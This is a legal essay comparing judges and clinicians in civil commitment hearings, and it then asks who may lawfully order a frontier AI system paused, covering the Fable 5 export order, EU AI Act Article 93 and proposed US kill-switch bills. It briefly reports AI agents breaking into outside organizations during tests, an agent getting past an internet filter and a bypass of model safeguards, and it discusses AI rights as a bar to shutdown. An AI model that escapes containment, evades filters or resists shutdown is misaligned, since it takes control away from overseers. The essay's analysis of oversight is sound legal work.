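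A judge's involvement does not guarantee a thorough inquiry. In *In the Matter of M.S.*, one Massachusetts judge held back-to-back hearings on a hospital's petitions to commit a woman and to medicate her, and granted both. In the New York case *Matter of Guttmacher (J.W.)*, the hospital's only witness was the doctor who wanted to medicate the patient, and the patient did not testify. These rulings bind only their own states, and *Harper* later held that the federal Constitution allows a committee of prison staff to approve forced medication without a judge.

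### What counts as a court in Europe

Article 5(4) of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles everyone in detention to have a court decide speedily whether the detention is lawful and order release if it is not. The European Court of Human Rights, which interprets the Convention, allows a specialist tribunal to act as this court if the tribunal is independent of the government and the parties, follows a fair judicial procedure and has the power to release the patient. Doctors may still make the first decision, but a hospital doctor like the ones in *Parham* could not act as the court that reviews it.

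In *X v. United Kingdom* (1981), the European Court found a violation of Article 5(4) because neither the English courts nor a mental health tribunal could both examine the medical grounds for confining X and order his release. An English court had sent X to Broadmoor, a secure hospital, after he wounded a coworker. He went home under supervision in 1971, but the Home Secretary, the minister responsible, recalled him in 1974. When X petitioned for habeas corpus, the judges could check little more than whether the minister had followed the statute, and could not properly examine whether X was still ill enough to need confinement. A tribunal could examine that question, but it could only advise the minister. After the judgment, Parliament gave the tribunals power to discharge such patients.

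*D.N. v. Switzerland* (2001) concerned impartiality. A woman in a psychiatric clinic asked a Swiss appeals commission to release her. One of its members, a psychiatrist, interviewed her and concluded before the hearing that she should stay. He then sat as one of the judges, the only psychiatrist among them. The European Court held that she had good reason to fear he had already made up his mind, and it did not require proof of actual bias. Walter Harper's complaint about Dr. Petrich, who voted on his own recommendation, would have been much stronger under this rule.

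European law is sometimes no stricter than American law. In *Nielsen v. Denmark* (1988), a 12-year-old boy spent more than five months in a psychiatric ward at his mother's request. The European Court held, by nine votes to seven, that this was an exercise of parental authority, not a deprivation of liberty, so Article 5 did not apply. Justice Stewart had reasoned in much the same way in *Parham*.

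### England's mixed tribunal

In England, a judge, a psychiatrist and a lay member with relevant experience hear a detained patient's case together, and each has one vote. They must order discharge unless the evidence satisfies them that the patient still meets the legal conditions for detention.

The psychiatrist on the tribunal can spot weaknesses in a colleague's evidence that the other two members would miss. In some cases, the psychiatrist also examines the patient before the hearing. This comes close to what went wrong in *D.N.*, but English courts have allowed it provided that the psychiatrist's view remains provisional. The patient's lawyer also cannot cross-examine a member of the tribunal. Under Berger's solution for American hearings, the psychiatrist testifies as a witness, who can be cross-examined, and a judge without specialist training decides. But the judge then has to evaluate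 the psychiatrist's evidence without expert help on the bench.

In England, clinicians and social workers can still confine people before a tribunal reviews the case. An approved mental health professional, usually a social worker, can have someone detained for assessment for up to 28 days if two doctors recommend it. The patient normally has to apply to the tribunal within the first 14 days. In *MH v. United Kingdom* (2013), a woman with a severe learning disability lacked the capacity to apply, and the European Court found that she had no effective way to get her case before a tribunal during the initial period. Ferguson had raised the same problem in California, and his solution was a hearing for everyone. The European Court required only that patients who cannot apply for themselves have some other effective way to get a hearing.

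The Mental Health Act 2025, which became law that December, extends the 14 days to 21. Patients detained for treatment rather than assessment can currently spend six months in the hospital before the detention needs renewal. The act cuts this to three months and requires hospitals to refer patients to the tribunal sooner if they have not applied themselves. The government plans to introduce the act in stages over about ten years.

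## Do judges decide better than clinicians?

In *Parham*, Chief Justice Burger suggested that the protection of a commitment hearing was largely illusory, citing studies with average hearing times of 3.8 and 9.2 minutes. A judge can hardly test a diagnosis in four minutes. But short hearings do not show that judges reach the wrong results, since many cases may be easy, or that a doctor deciding alone would do better. Burger took the figures as a reason to do without hearings, but they could also be a reason to make hearings longer.

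The figures are also hard to reconcile with Burger's complaint that hearings would take up too much of psychiatrists' time. Four minutes of testimony takes little time, although travel and waiting might take a morning. Perlin aimed his empirical reply to *Parham* at this complaint, so it concerns the time hearings take rather than their accuracy.

### What judges did in North Carolina

Other early studies were just as discouraging. Hiday's *Reformed Commitment Procedures* (1977) lists average hearing lengths of 1.6 minutes in one urban court, 1.9 minutes in Texas and 4.7 minutes in Arizona. Arizona's courts followed the psychiatrist in more than 96% of cases, and two other studies found that courts did so every time.

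Hiday studied whether the new commitment laws of the 1970s had changed this. North Carolina's law required clear, cogent and convincing evidence that a person was mentally ill or "inebriate" and imminently dangerous. Every patient had a lawyer, while the state usually had none. From September to December 1975, Hiday followed 132 cases before three judges in one mostly urban county, about four-fifths of the hearings held there.

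The judges dismissed 59 cases without a formal hearing because the psychiatrist recommended release or voluntary treatment. Two patients ran away and one died. The remaining 70 cases went to hearings, which averaged 18.5 minutes. Patients contested commitment in 64 of them. Psychiatrists recommended commitment in 56 of the contested cases, and the judges agreed in 42 of those 56 (75%).

That suggests the judges had some independence, but it depended heavily on whether anyone asked about danger. In 37% of the hearings, neither the judge nor the patient's lawyer raised the subject, and the judge committed every patient the psychiatrist wanted committed. When one of them did raise it, the judge rejected 43% of the psychiatrists' recommendations to commit. Hiday also assessed for herself whether the evidence in each case showed imminent danger.

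| Share of patients committed | Evidence showed imminent danger | Evidence did not show it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge or lawyer raised the subject | 72.7% | 30% |
| Neither raised it | 100% | 100% |

The first row is good evidence that a hearing can improve a decision. Once someone asked about danger, the judges were fairly good at telling strong cases from weak ones. But lawyers may have asked more questions when a case already looked weak, so the questions may not explain all the releases. The judges also released about a quarter of the patients whom Hiday thought dangerous on the evidence. Some of those releases may have been mistakes, although the law required stronger proof than she did.

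In one case, relatives complained that a man was withdrawn, did not eat and was violent. His lawyer showed that he had been listening to the World Series in his bedroom, that he ate at work and in sandwich shops, and that he had threatened only to make the relatives move out of his house. The judge conceded that there was no evidence of danger but committed him anyway, explaining that psychiatrists had "tests and tricks not known to us". Judges deferred to psychiatrists this openly in 15.6% of the contested cases.

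### An outside examiner in Virginia

Parry, Turkheimer and Hundley (1992), in *A Comparison of Commitment and Recommitment Hearings*, studied hearings at Western State Hospital in Virginia where, as an extra safeguard, a clinician from outside the hospital examined each patient and made a recommendation to the judge. Observers attended all 374 commitment hearings there in the summer of 1988, except those in which the main diagnosis was substance abuse. About half were initial commitments. The others were recommitments, which decided whether to keep patients whose previous orders had run out. Those patients had been in the hospital an average of 7.8 years.

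| | Initial commitments (190) | Recommitments (184) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of hearing | 16.7 minutes | 10.5 minutes |
| Outside examiner recommended involuntary hospitalization | 70.0% | 98.9% |
| Judge ordered it | 69.5% | 98.4% |
| Lawyer did not confer with the patient | 46.3% | 81.5% |

The examiners' and judges' totals are almost identical, so there is little sign that the judges added a check of their own, though the two groups may have disagreed about some patients.

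In the initial hearings, the hospital's staff favored inpatient treatment for 84% of patients, though sometimes only by implication. The outside examiners recommended it, voluntary or involuntary, for 76%, and the judges ordered it for 76%. If these figures are comparable, the outside examiners, who were also clinicians, accounted for most of the disagreement with the hospital. That supports using an outside expert more than using a judge, although an examiner who must report to a judge may be more careful than one who decides alone.

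The judges also applied the legal conditions loosely. They relied on 343 findings of danger or inability to care for oneself, 139 of them without explicit evidence presented at the hearing. They released only one of the 184 recommitment patients outright. That patient had one of the only two private lawyers in the study, which suggests that a better lawyer may have made the difference, but one case is far too little to prove it.

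Turkheimer and Parry (1992) examined the gap between commitment policy and practice in a separate article, *Why the gap?*. Parry and colleagues look outside the courtroom for part of the explanation. The court paid lawyers and examiners a flat fee per case, and less for recommitments. More importantly, the community had few places for patients with long-term illnesses. Judges had to either release people who might get no care or stretch the criterion for finding them unable to care for themselves. J.R. had stayed in a Georgia hospital partly for the same lack of alternatives, and having a judge decide instead of a doctor does not create any.

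Writing some thirty years after the legal reforms, Brooks argues that courts still have not become the check on psychiatrists that reformers expected. He blames lawyers who fail to represent patients vigorously, and psychiatrists who rely on clinical judgment alone and do not want legal standards to interfere with treatment. Hiday's results support his point about lawyers and also suggest that courts can act as a check when someone asks the right questions.

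### Why agreement tells us so little

Suppose psychiatrists recommend commitment for 100 patients, and 20 of them do not meet the legal conditions. A judge who approves every recommendation makes 20 mistakes. A second judge rejects 20 recommendations, 14 correctly and 6 wrongly. That judge makes 12 mistakes, because 6 of the approvals are also wrong. A third judge rejects 20 recommendations at random and makes 32 mistakes on average.

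The second and third judges both agree with the psychiatrists 80% of the time, but one makes far better decisions than the other. The judge who always agrees does better than one of them and worse than the other. If the psychiatrists had been right about all 100 patients, always agreeing would have been the best a judge could do. We therefore cannot tell from an agreement rate whether the psychiatrists are accurate or the judges are passive unless we also know how many of the recommendations were right.

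Hiday counted agreement of 80% or more as deference, although she acknowledged that a judge and a psychiatrist can reach the same conclusion independently. Her stronger evidence comes from the hearings in which nobody asked about danger, because a judge who has heard only a psychiatrist's conclusion about danger has little basis for an independent finding.

Psychiatrists may also filter out the weaker cases. In *Process Analysis of Judges' Commitment Decisions* (1986), five Massachusetts judges rated 35 patients at commitment hearings, nearly all of which ended in commitment. The study suggests that psychiatrists may have set too high a threshold for petitioning. If so, the commitment rate was high because the doctors were cautious, and they may not have sought commitment for some patients who qualified.

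The prospect of a hearing can have the same effect. Lawyers in North Carolina told Hiday that psychiatrists sometimes changed a recommendation from commitment to release after receiving a subpoena, or even the threat of one. Lawyers subpoenaed ten psychiatrists in her sample, and only two came to court. A psychiatrist who withdraws a weak recommendation because someone might question it has responded to the court's authority. The agreement rate doesn't show that response, because the judge and the psychiatrist end up agreeing.

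### How to measure accuracy

Monahan, in *Empirical Analyses of Civil Commitment* (1977), described Hiday's study and others like it as research on how particular places put commitment law into practice. A larger sample would not make such research a test of whether judges decide accurately. According to Virginia Courts, presiding judges filled out a two-page form for every commitment hearing held in May 2007, 1,526 in all. A judge's own form can record the decision and the reasons for it, but not a mistake the judge did not notice.

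Records of what happens to patients later are also hard to interpret. *Effect of Delays in Civil Commitment Hearings on Outcomes Among Psychiatric Inpatients* (2019) examined whether delays in hearings were linked to longer stays and more readmissions within one university hospital system. Neither outcome shows whether a commitment was justified. A patient can relapse months after a judge has rightly released him, and one who does well after commitment might have done just as well at home.

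A good study would have several assessors examine the same patients and apply the same legal standard, without knowing what the doctor or judge had decided. The standard has to be fixed because a judge who releases more patients than a doctor could look more accurate under a narrow law and less accurate under a broad one. *The Pendulum Swings from Deinstitutionalization to Expanded Civil Commitment* (2026) describes how American states moved from broad commitment laws to narrower ones, and its title suggests a recent move back.

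The study would also need to count needless confinements and mistaken releases separately, because people who think one error is much worse than the other may reasonably prefer a procedure that makes more mistakes overall if it makes fewer of the worse kind.

Comparing judges with clinicians is hard mainly because nobody can observe what a confined patient would have done if free. Randomly assigning patients to a clinical inquiry like Georgia's or to a court hearing would help. If the courts released more patients, and their group came to no more harm than the other group, the doctors had probably confined people needlessly. Such an experiment would raise ethical objections. A weaker alternative would compare strict and lenient judges in a place that assigns cases by rotation. That could show what happens when judges release more people, but not how doctors would have decided.

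The figures on forced medication from New Jersey, and those Justice Kennedy cited in *Harper*, have a similar limit because they all describe decisions by clinical reviewers. They compare inside reviewers with outside ones, so they are relevant to how independent a reviewer should be, but they cannot show whether a judge would have done better than either.

### Being heard

Hearings are also meant to let people participate, which Berger identifies as a second value underlying due process, besides accuracy. People should have some say in a decision about their own lives and receive an explanation, even if the result stays the same.

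Patients got little of this at the Virginia hearings. At initial commitment hearings, the judge asked the patient no questions in 55% of cases, and asked whether the patient wanted to stay in the hospital in only 7%. In 68%, the judge did not mention the right to appeal. Observers recorded what judges did, which doesn't show how patients felt, and a patient may find a short hearing fair or a long one humiliating. Still, it seems unlikely that most of these patients felt the judge had considered their side.

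*Not so civil commitment* similarly complains that under American law today, people facing commitment may wait weeks or more for a hearing that ends within minutes. The article bases its proposed reforms on procedural justice, the idea that people care about how authorities reach a decision as well as what they decide. Bersoff, who also uses social psychologists' research on procedural justice, argues that informal procedures are likely to make clinicians' errors worse and so conflict with both fairness and accuracy.

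A doctor could, in principle, give patients a better opportunity to speak than a hurried judge. Berger notes that good psychiatric practice includes considering what patients want and answering their questions, though he doubts that many state hospitals have enough good psychiatrists to do this well. But psychiatrists also listen in order to diagnose. When a patient says she does not need treatment, her psychiatrist may treat this as a sign of her illness rather than as the argument it would be before a judge.

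### Expertise as a kind of bias

Berger thinks psychiatrists can pass the law's tests of neutrality and independence, but he worries about their expertise. Professional training gives people shared assumptions about how the world works, which he regards as a kind of bias. These assumptions are especially hard to notice because learning them is part of becoming an expert. Psychiatrists may disagree bitterly about a patient, but nearly all of them accept the basic principles of their field. A second psychiatrist can therefore catch a careless diagnosis more easily than an assumption the whole profession shares.

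One such assumption is that it is safer to treat a person who might be ill than to leave that person alone. Hiday adds that psychiatrists feel responsible for what their patients do after release. A violent act by a former patient makes headlines, but few people notice when a harmless patient stays in the hospital too long. Still, psychiatrists in her study recommended release or voluntary treatment in nearly half the cases. She attributes this partly to pressure from lawyers and partly to patients having recovered or sobered up before the hearing.

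Berger therefore wants the psychiatrist to testify and a judge to decide. The judge would usually learn from the expert but could reject a conclusion that strayed too far from common sense, much as a jury can refuse to apply a law it considers unjust. Berger doubts that later review by a court would be enough, because few patients would have the time and money to seek it and the reviewing judge would see only a written record. He also suggests that judges should perhaps not spend long hearing only mental health cases, because they might lose their outsider's view.

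This works only if judges are willing to disagree with experts, and Berger admits that many are not. The judge in the World Series case had no psychiatric training, but used that as a reason to defer. Hiday's figures suggest that lawyers matter too. A judge without training needs someone to point out what the expert has left unexplained.

Stephen Morse, a scholar of mental health law, would limit the expert's role further. Bersoff quotes his claim that the ultimate question in this field "is always social, moral, political, and legal". According to Berger, Morse would let psychiatrists report what a patient said and did, including things an untrained observer would miss, but would leave the conclusion to representatives of society.

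Berger thinks this division is unworkable because psychiatrists form an overall impression of a patient and cannot easily separate what they observed from what they inferred. He also asks why psychiatrists could not represent society, since judges are professionals too and are supposed to be insulated from politics. He answers that judges can reflect a wider range of views because they lack specialist training.

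In one of Hiday's cases, the evidence against a man was that he had spent a night outdoors in a sleeping bag at 26°F, and the judge committed him. Hiday believed that nobody would have called this dangerous without the psychiatrist's diagnosis and recommendation. Morse could reply that anyone can judge the risk of a cold night. A psychiatrist could answer that a delusional person may not notice the cold or come inside when it gets worse. That is a good reason to hear the psychiatrist, but it does not settle how much risk justifies locking someone up.

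Burger's objection that an untrained judge would still have to make a psychiatric decision is strongest on questions such as whether a child's illness will respond to a particular treatment. But on Berger's account, the judge only has to decide whether the expert's reasons are good enough, not produce a diagnosis from scratch. Courts do this in other fields. In Berger's example of a lawsuit over a dog bite, the court needed medical experts to establish the cause and extent of the injuries, but nobody concluded that a doctor should decide the lawsuit.

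Bersoff criticizes *Parham* on accuracy. He cites the justices' own doubts about psychiatry and cognitive psychologists' research on how people make decisions, particularly in clinical and forensic work. He concludes that this research is incompatible with a preference for nonlegal decision-makers. The research undermines the idea that doctors are accurate enough to need no check, but it is weaker evidence that judges are more accurate, because some of it concerns human decision-making in general, including that of judges. Berger points out that psychiatrists' poor record in diagnosis and prediction may mean that the questions are hard for anyone to answer.

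### The professional judgment standard

In *Youngberg v. Romeo* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court went further in deferring to clinicians. Nicholas Romeo, a man with a profound intellectual disability, suffered repeated injuries in a Pennsylvania state institution, and his mother sued on his behalf. The Court held that judges should presume that a professional's decisions about his care were valid. They could impose liability only if a decision was "such a substantial departure from accepted professional judgment, practice, or standards" that it showed the professional had not based it on professional judgment.

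The standard prevents a judge from choosing the best of several acceptable options. Suppose a treating psychologist keeps a resident in a large institution, and three other experts testify that a group home would suit her better. A judge who agrees with the three must still uphold the psychologist's choice if it falls within accepted practice.

Federal appeals courts have applied this rule strictly, according to Bersoff. The Second Circuit held that even if every expert preferred another placement, the court could ask only whether the chosen one departed substantially from prevailing standards. In *United States v. Charters* (1988), the Fourth Circuit let expert witnesses address only whether a treatment decision was so far outside professional bounds that it had to be arbitrary. Proof of ordinary negligence is not enough. Plaintiffs have occasionally won, as in *Clark v. Cohen* (1986), where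 the professionals all agreed that a resident could live somewhere less restrictive. Bersoff asks whether plaintiffs could win with anything less than such unanimity or proof that the state ignored its own professionals.

*Youngberg* concerned the care of someone already in an institution, so it did not decide who must make the finding needed to confine a person. If judges applied its standard at commitment hearings, they would ask only whether a professional had used judgment in concluding that the patient was dangerous, not whether he was. The man who had been listening to the World Series could then be committed even if the judge was sure he was harmless. In *Vitek*, the Supreme Court had rejected Nebraska's similar claim that a doctor's finding settled the matter.

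## Who can order an AI system paused under present law?

Present law treats an AI system as property, so its owner may pause it without anyone's permission. A government body can order a pause only if a statute authorizes it to, and in the United States it must give the owner due process.

### When developers pause their own systems

A developer that pauses its own model may owe damages to customers who paid for access, if their contracts do not let it withdraw the model. But unless a statute says otherwise, nobody has to make a finding before the pause, and the person who built the model may also be the one who decides to pause it.

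OpenAI and Anthropic used this freedom in 2026. In July, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI test. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company then halted one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. The evaluation group METR examined the incident from outside, but published its findings eight days after OpenAI announced the pause. After its models broke into three organizations during misconfigured tests, Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September, after an agent got past an internet filter, OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models.

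Most of these measures stopped a model's training rather than its operation, so they were narrower than a suspension. No law required either company to let anyone else decide when to stop or resume.

### Who took Claude Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, a letter from the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, wherever they were and including Anthropic's own employees, from accessing either model without a license. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

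Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an order covering foreign nationals, and Anthropic extended the suspension to Americans because it could not separate the two groups. The order did not stop Anthropic from running the models for its American staff.

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the restriction on Mythos 5. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and a commitment to work with the government on future releases. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

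It is less clear who had assessed the danger. Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that handles export controls. S&P Global (2026) reports that he told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. He said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", but when members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he answered that this work belonged to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's AI testing center. Anthropic reports that CAISI later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's summary is accurate, the government's experts rated the original safeguards more highly than the order implied.

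The government and Anthropic disagreed about the facts. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's version, as told by the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. Sacks said that the technique made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor. In its own tests, every other model it tried, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

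A neutral factfinder could have checked that claim by giving the same task to the other models. An export attorney quoted in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* defends acting without a factfinder, arguing that officials who fear a dangerous capability is spreading should stop it first and settle the technical merits later. That is a good argument for a short suspension, but it leaves open who was supposed to settle the merits afterwards.

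### Was access to Fable 5 an export?

Commerce acted through an "is-informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a license for certain exports, effective immediately. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes Commerce's action as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

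Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

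Both grounds are weaker because a person who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model's weights, and BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably be unnecessary if Commerce already had that power. The regulation on military intelligence also fits the order poorly because it concerns named countries, while the order covered foreign nationals from every country.

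Commerce's best reply may be distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough, because programmers can also work backwards, with difficulty, from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program inside the United States as an export. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to Commerce. He thinks some of the model's answers could count as controlled technology if they helped someone carry out a cyberattack, though that would not obviously justify blocking all the others.

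Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. A week later Commerce withdrew the controls, so Anthropic got its models back through negotiation rather than a judge's ruling.

### The European procedure

The European Union has given a public body an express power to take a model off the market. The EU AI Act applies it to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The procedure can run through four steps:

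1. **Alert.** Under Article 90, a scientific panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.
2. **Evaluation.** Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model to investigate such a risk, or because the company's answers to its questions were insufficient. The Commission may appoint outside experts for this, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code.
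3. **Measures.** Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, and the Commission can accept the company's promises and make them binding.
4. **Court review.** The company can ask the EU's courts to annul a binding decision. Bringing the case does not automatically suspend the decision, though the court can order that.

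The experts on the panel can start this process with an alert, but they cannot decide its outcome. The Commission need not act on an alert, and the AI Office can begin an evaluation without one. The Commission both investigates and decides, much like the medical board in *Withrow v. Larkin*, and a judge becomes involved only if the company goes to court.

The European Commission's *Article 93* sets surprisingly looser conditions for the most drastic measures than for milder ones. The Commission can demand steps to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. The line on restriction, withdrawal and recall has no such condition, only the general requirement that any measure be "necessary and appropriate". A company would probably argue that a recall without an evaluation was disproportionate, and proportionality is a general principle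 of EU law.

Although Article 93 uses the word "request", a company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company also has a right to be heard. A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* refers to procedural rights taken from the EU's product safety rules. Those rules give a company at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect. If the matter is too urgent for that, the company must be heard as soon as possible afterwards.

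So far the Commission has mostly requested information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. That autumn it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every instance in which their models had escaped containment, in questions the scientific panel helped write. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, mentions these requests but no restriction, withdrawal or recall.

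Article 93 may also not cover some of the incidents that worried the panel. Its strongest measures concern a model's availability on the market, but OpenAI was testing an unreleased model when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

### What American law allows

No federal statute gives any official a general power to pause an AI system. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for showing new models to the government before release. The accord that six technology chiefs signed with President Trump in September is also voluntary (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). But Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate, so the threat of another letter may pressure companies to take part in the voluntary arrangement.

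Older laws apply to particular uses of AI. The Federal Trade Commission can ask a judge to stop an unfair or deceptive practice, and state attorneys general have similar powers under consumer protection law. Unlike the Commerce letter, these cases start in court unless the company settles.

Members of Congress have proposed letting cabinet secretaries order AI systems paused. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two such bills, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives more detail on the second.

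| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who could order a halt | The Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials |
| When | The Secretary finds "an imminent catastrophic risk" | The system has caused certain catastrophic incidents |
| What the order could reach | Development, release or internal use of a frontier model | Systems offered to others that cost over $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year |

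Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill might not have covered that breach, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company has not offered to anyone else. The FRONTIER Act would cover internal use and would let the Secretary act before any harm occurred. That makes it more useful in an emergency, but the Secretary would have to predict what a model will do, which is as hard to check as a prediction about a patient.

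Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Trump still opposes anything he thinks would hold the industry back. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026) reports that Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without her Republican co-author.

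The states have not created a general power to order an AI system paused. Tennessee's legislature dropped a suspension remedy from its 2026 bill, and New York's law on companion chatbots covers only a narrow class of products. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not let an official stop a model.

### When officials may act first and hold a hearing later

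If an American agency ordered a pause, the company could claim due process, but its customers probably could not. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court held that residents of a nursing home had no right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's certification, even though many might have to move. The government had acted against the home and harmed the residents only indirectly. Legion LegalTech's claim that Commerce had exceeded its powers does not depend on a right to a hearing.

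A company would normally expect to be heard before it lost anything. Three Supreme Court cases show when the hearing can wait.

In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908), health inspectors decided that 47 barrels of poultry in a warehouse had gone bad, and they demanded the barrels so they could destroy them. The company argued that there was no emergency, because the poultry would keep in cold storage for another three months, which left time for a hearing. The Court left it largely to the legislature to decide whether a hearing had to come first. But the company could sue afterwards, and the inspectors would then have to prove to a jury that the food had been unfit, because their own finding would not be binding.

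*Barry v. Barchi* (1979) concerned a harness racing trainer in New York. A test found a stimulant in his horse after a race, and the state suspended his license for 15 days without a formal hearing. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a hearing, because the test gave it good reason to think he was at fault. But the Court held the suspension unconstitutional because the law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards, so a trainer could serve his whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it.

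In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), a federal agency suspended the president of an Iowa bank after a grand jury had charged him with fraud. He was entitled to a hearing within 30 days of asking for one and a decision within 60 days of the hearing. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld this timetable. It weighed how much the delay would hurt him, why the government needed the time, and how likely the suspension was to be a mistake. On the last point, it relied on the grand jury's independence from the agency.

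A dangerous AI system could easily meet the first requirement, a good reason to hurry. A pause is also easier to defend than what happened to the poultry, because the company gets its model back. But the Chicago company could seek damages, while an AI company probably could not recover its lost sales from the federal government. The government is immune from most claims over its officials' policy choices. That makes a prompt hearing more important. Ninety days might be too long for a frontier model, which could lose much of its lead over competitors in that time.

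The Fable 5 order looks weakest on disclosure of the evidence behind it. Barchi knew about the laboratory test, and Mallen had the grand jury's charges. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern, and a company cannot rebut a finding it has not seen. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the President had ordered a company to sell its wind farms near a Navy site. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and answer it, even though the order concerned national security.

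Anthropic might have had a good case under *Ralls*, but it would have been offline while it sued. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual rules on how courts review agencies. A company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or beyond the department's powers, but it is much harder to argue that the department got the facts wrong.

### Would a jury have to decide?

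In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court limited what agencies can decide for themselves. The Securities and Exchange Commission had accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of fraud, tried the case before its own administrative judge, and fined him and his firm $300,000. Six justices held that he was entitled to a jury trial in federal court because the accusation closely resembled fraud claims that juries had long heard, and because the fine was meant to punish and deter him, not to compensate anyone.

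The jury requirement in *Jarkesy* probably doesn't apply to a pause order. An order to stop doing something dangerous is more like an injunction, which judges have traditionally issued without a jury, and it takes no money as punishment. A company might argue that a pause imposed to punish it for a past incident is different, but the ruling was about fines.

A company fined for ignoring a pause order might have a right to a jury trial. The Kill Switch Act would allow fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. If the Department of Homeland Security imposed that fine itself, the company would cite *Jarkesy*. The department would rely on *Atlas Roofing* (1977), in which the Court let an agency fine employers for unsafe workplaces without a jury because Congress had created duties unknown to the common law. The Court read that case narrowly in *Jarkesy* but did not overrule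 it. A duty to shut down a dangerous AI system looks more like a workplace safety rule than like the fraud in *Jarkesy*, which favors the department. Even if the company won the right to a jury, the jury would decide only whether it had to pay, and the order to stop the model could remain in force.

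## If an AI had rights, would a finding by technical experts be enough?

A finding by technical experts would probably not be enough if a government ordered the pause and meant it to last. Experts might lawfully stop a rights-bearing AI for a few days based on their finding alone, but the commitment cases suggest that someone would then have to hear the system's side. This is an argument by analogy, because no court has decided that an AI system is entitled to due process, and the nearest precedents concern patients and prisoners.

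The argument also depends on three assumptions, none of which is true today. American law would have to recognize an AI system as a natural person. The Constitution's due process clauses, which protect any "person", would have to cover it. And continuing to run would have to count as a liberty interest.

### Reasons not to assume it

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told the *Guardian* that giving AI systems rights "would mean we're not allowed to shut them down." The essay *We Don't Need to Choose Between AI Rights and Human Safety* (2026) quotes him and replies that governments jail people all the time, even though people have rights. The reply is legally correct, but hearings take time, and a dangerous system may do harm within minutes. A company could also invoke its model's rights against a regulator to keep a profitable product running.

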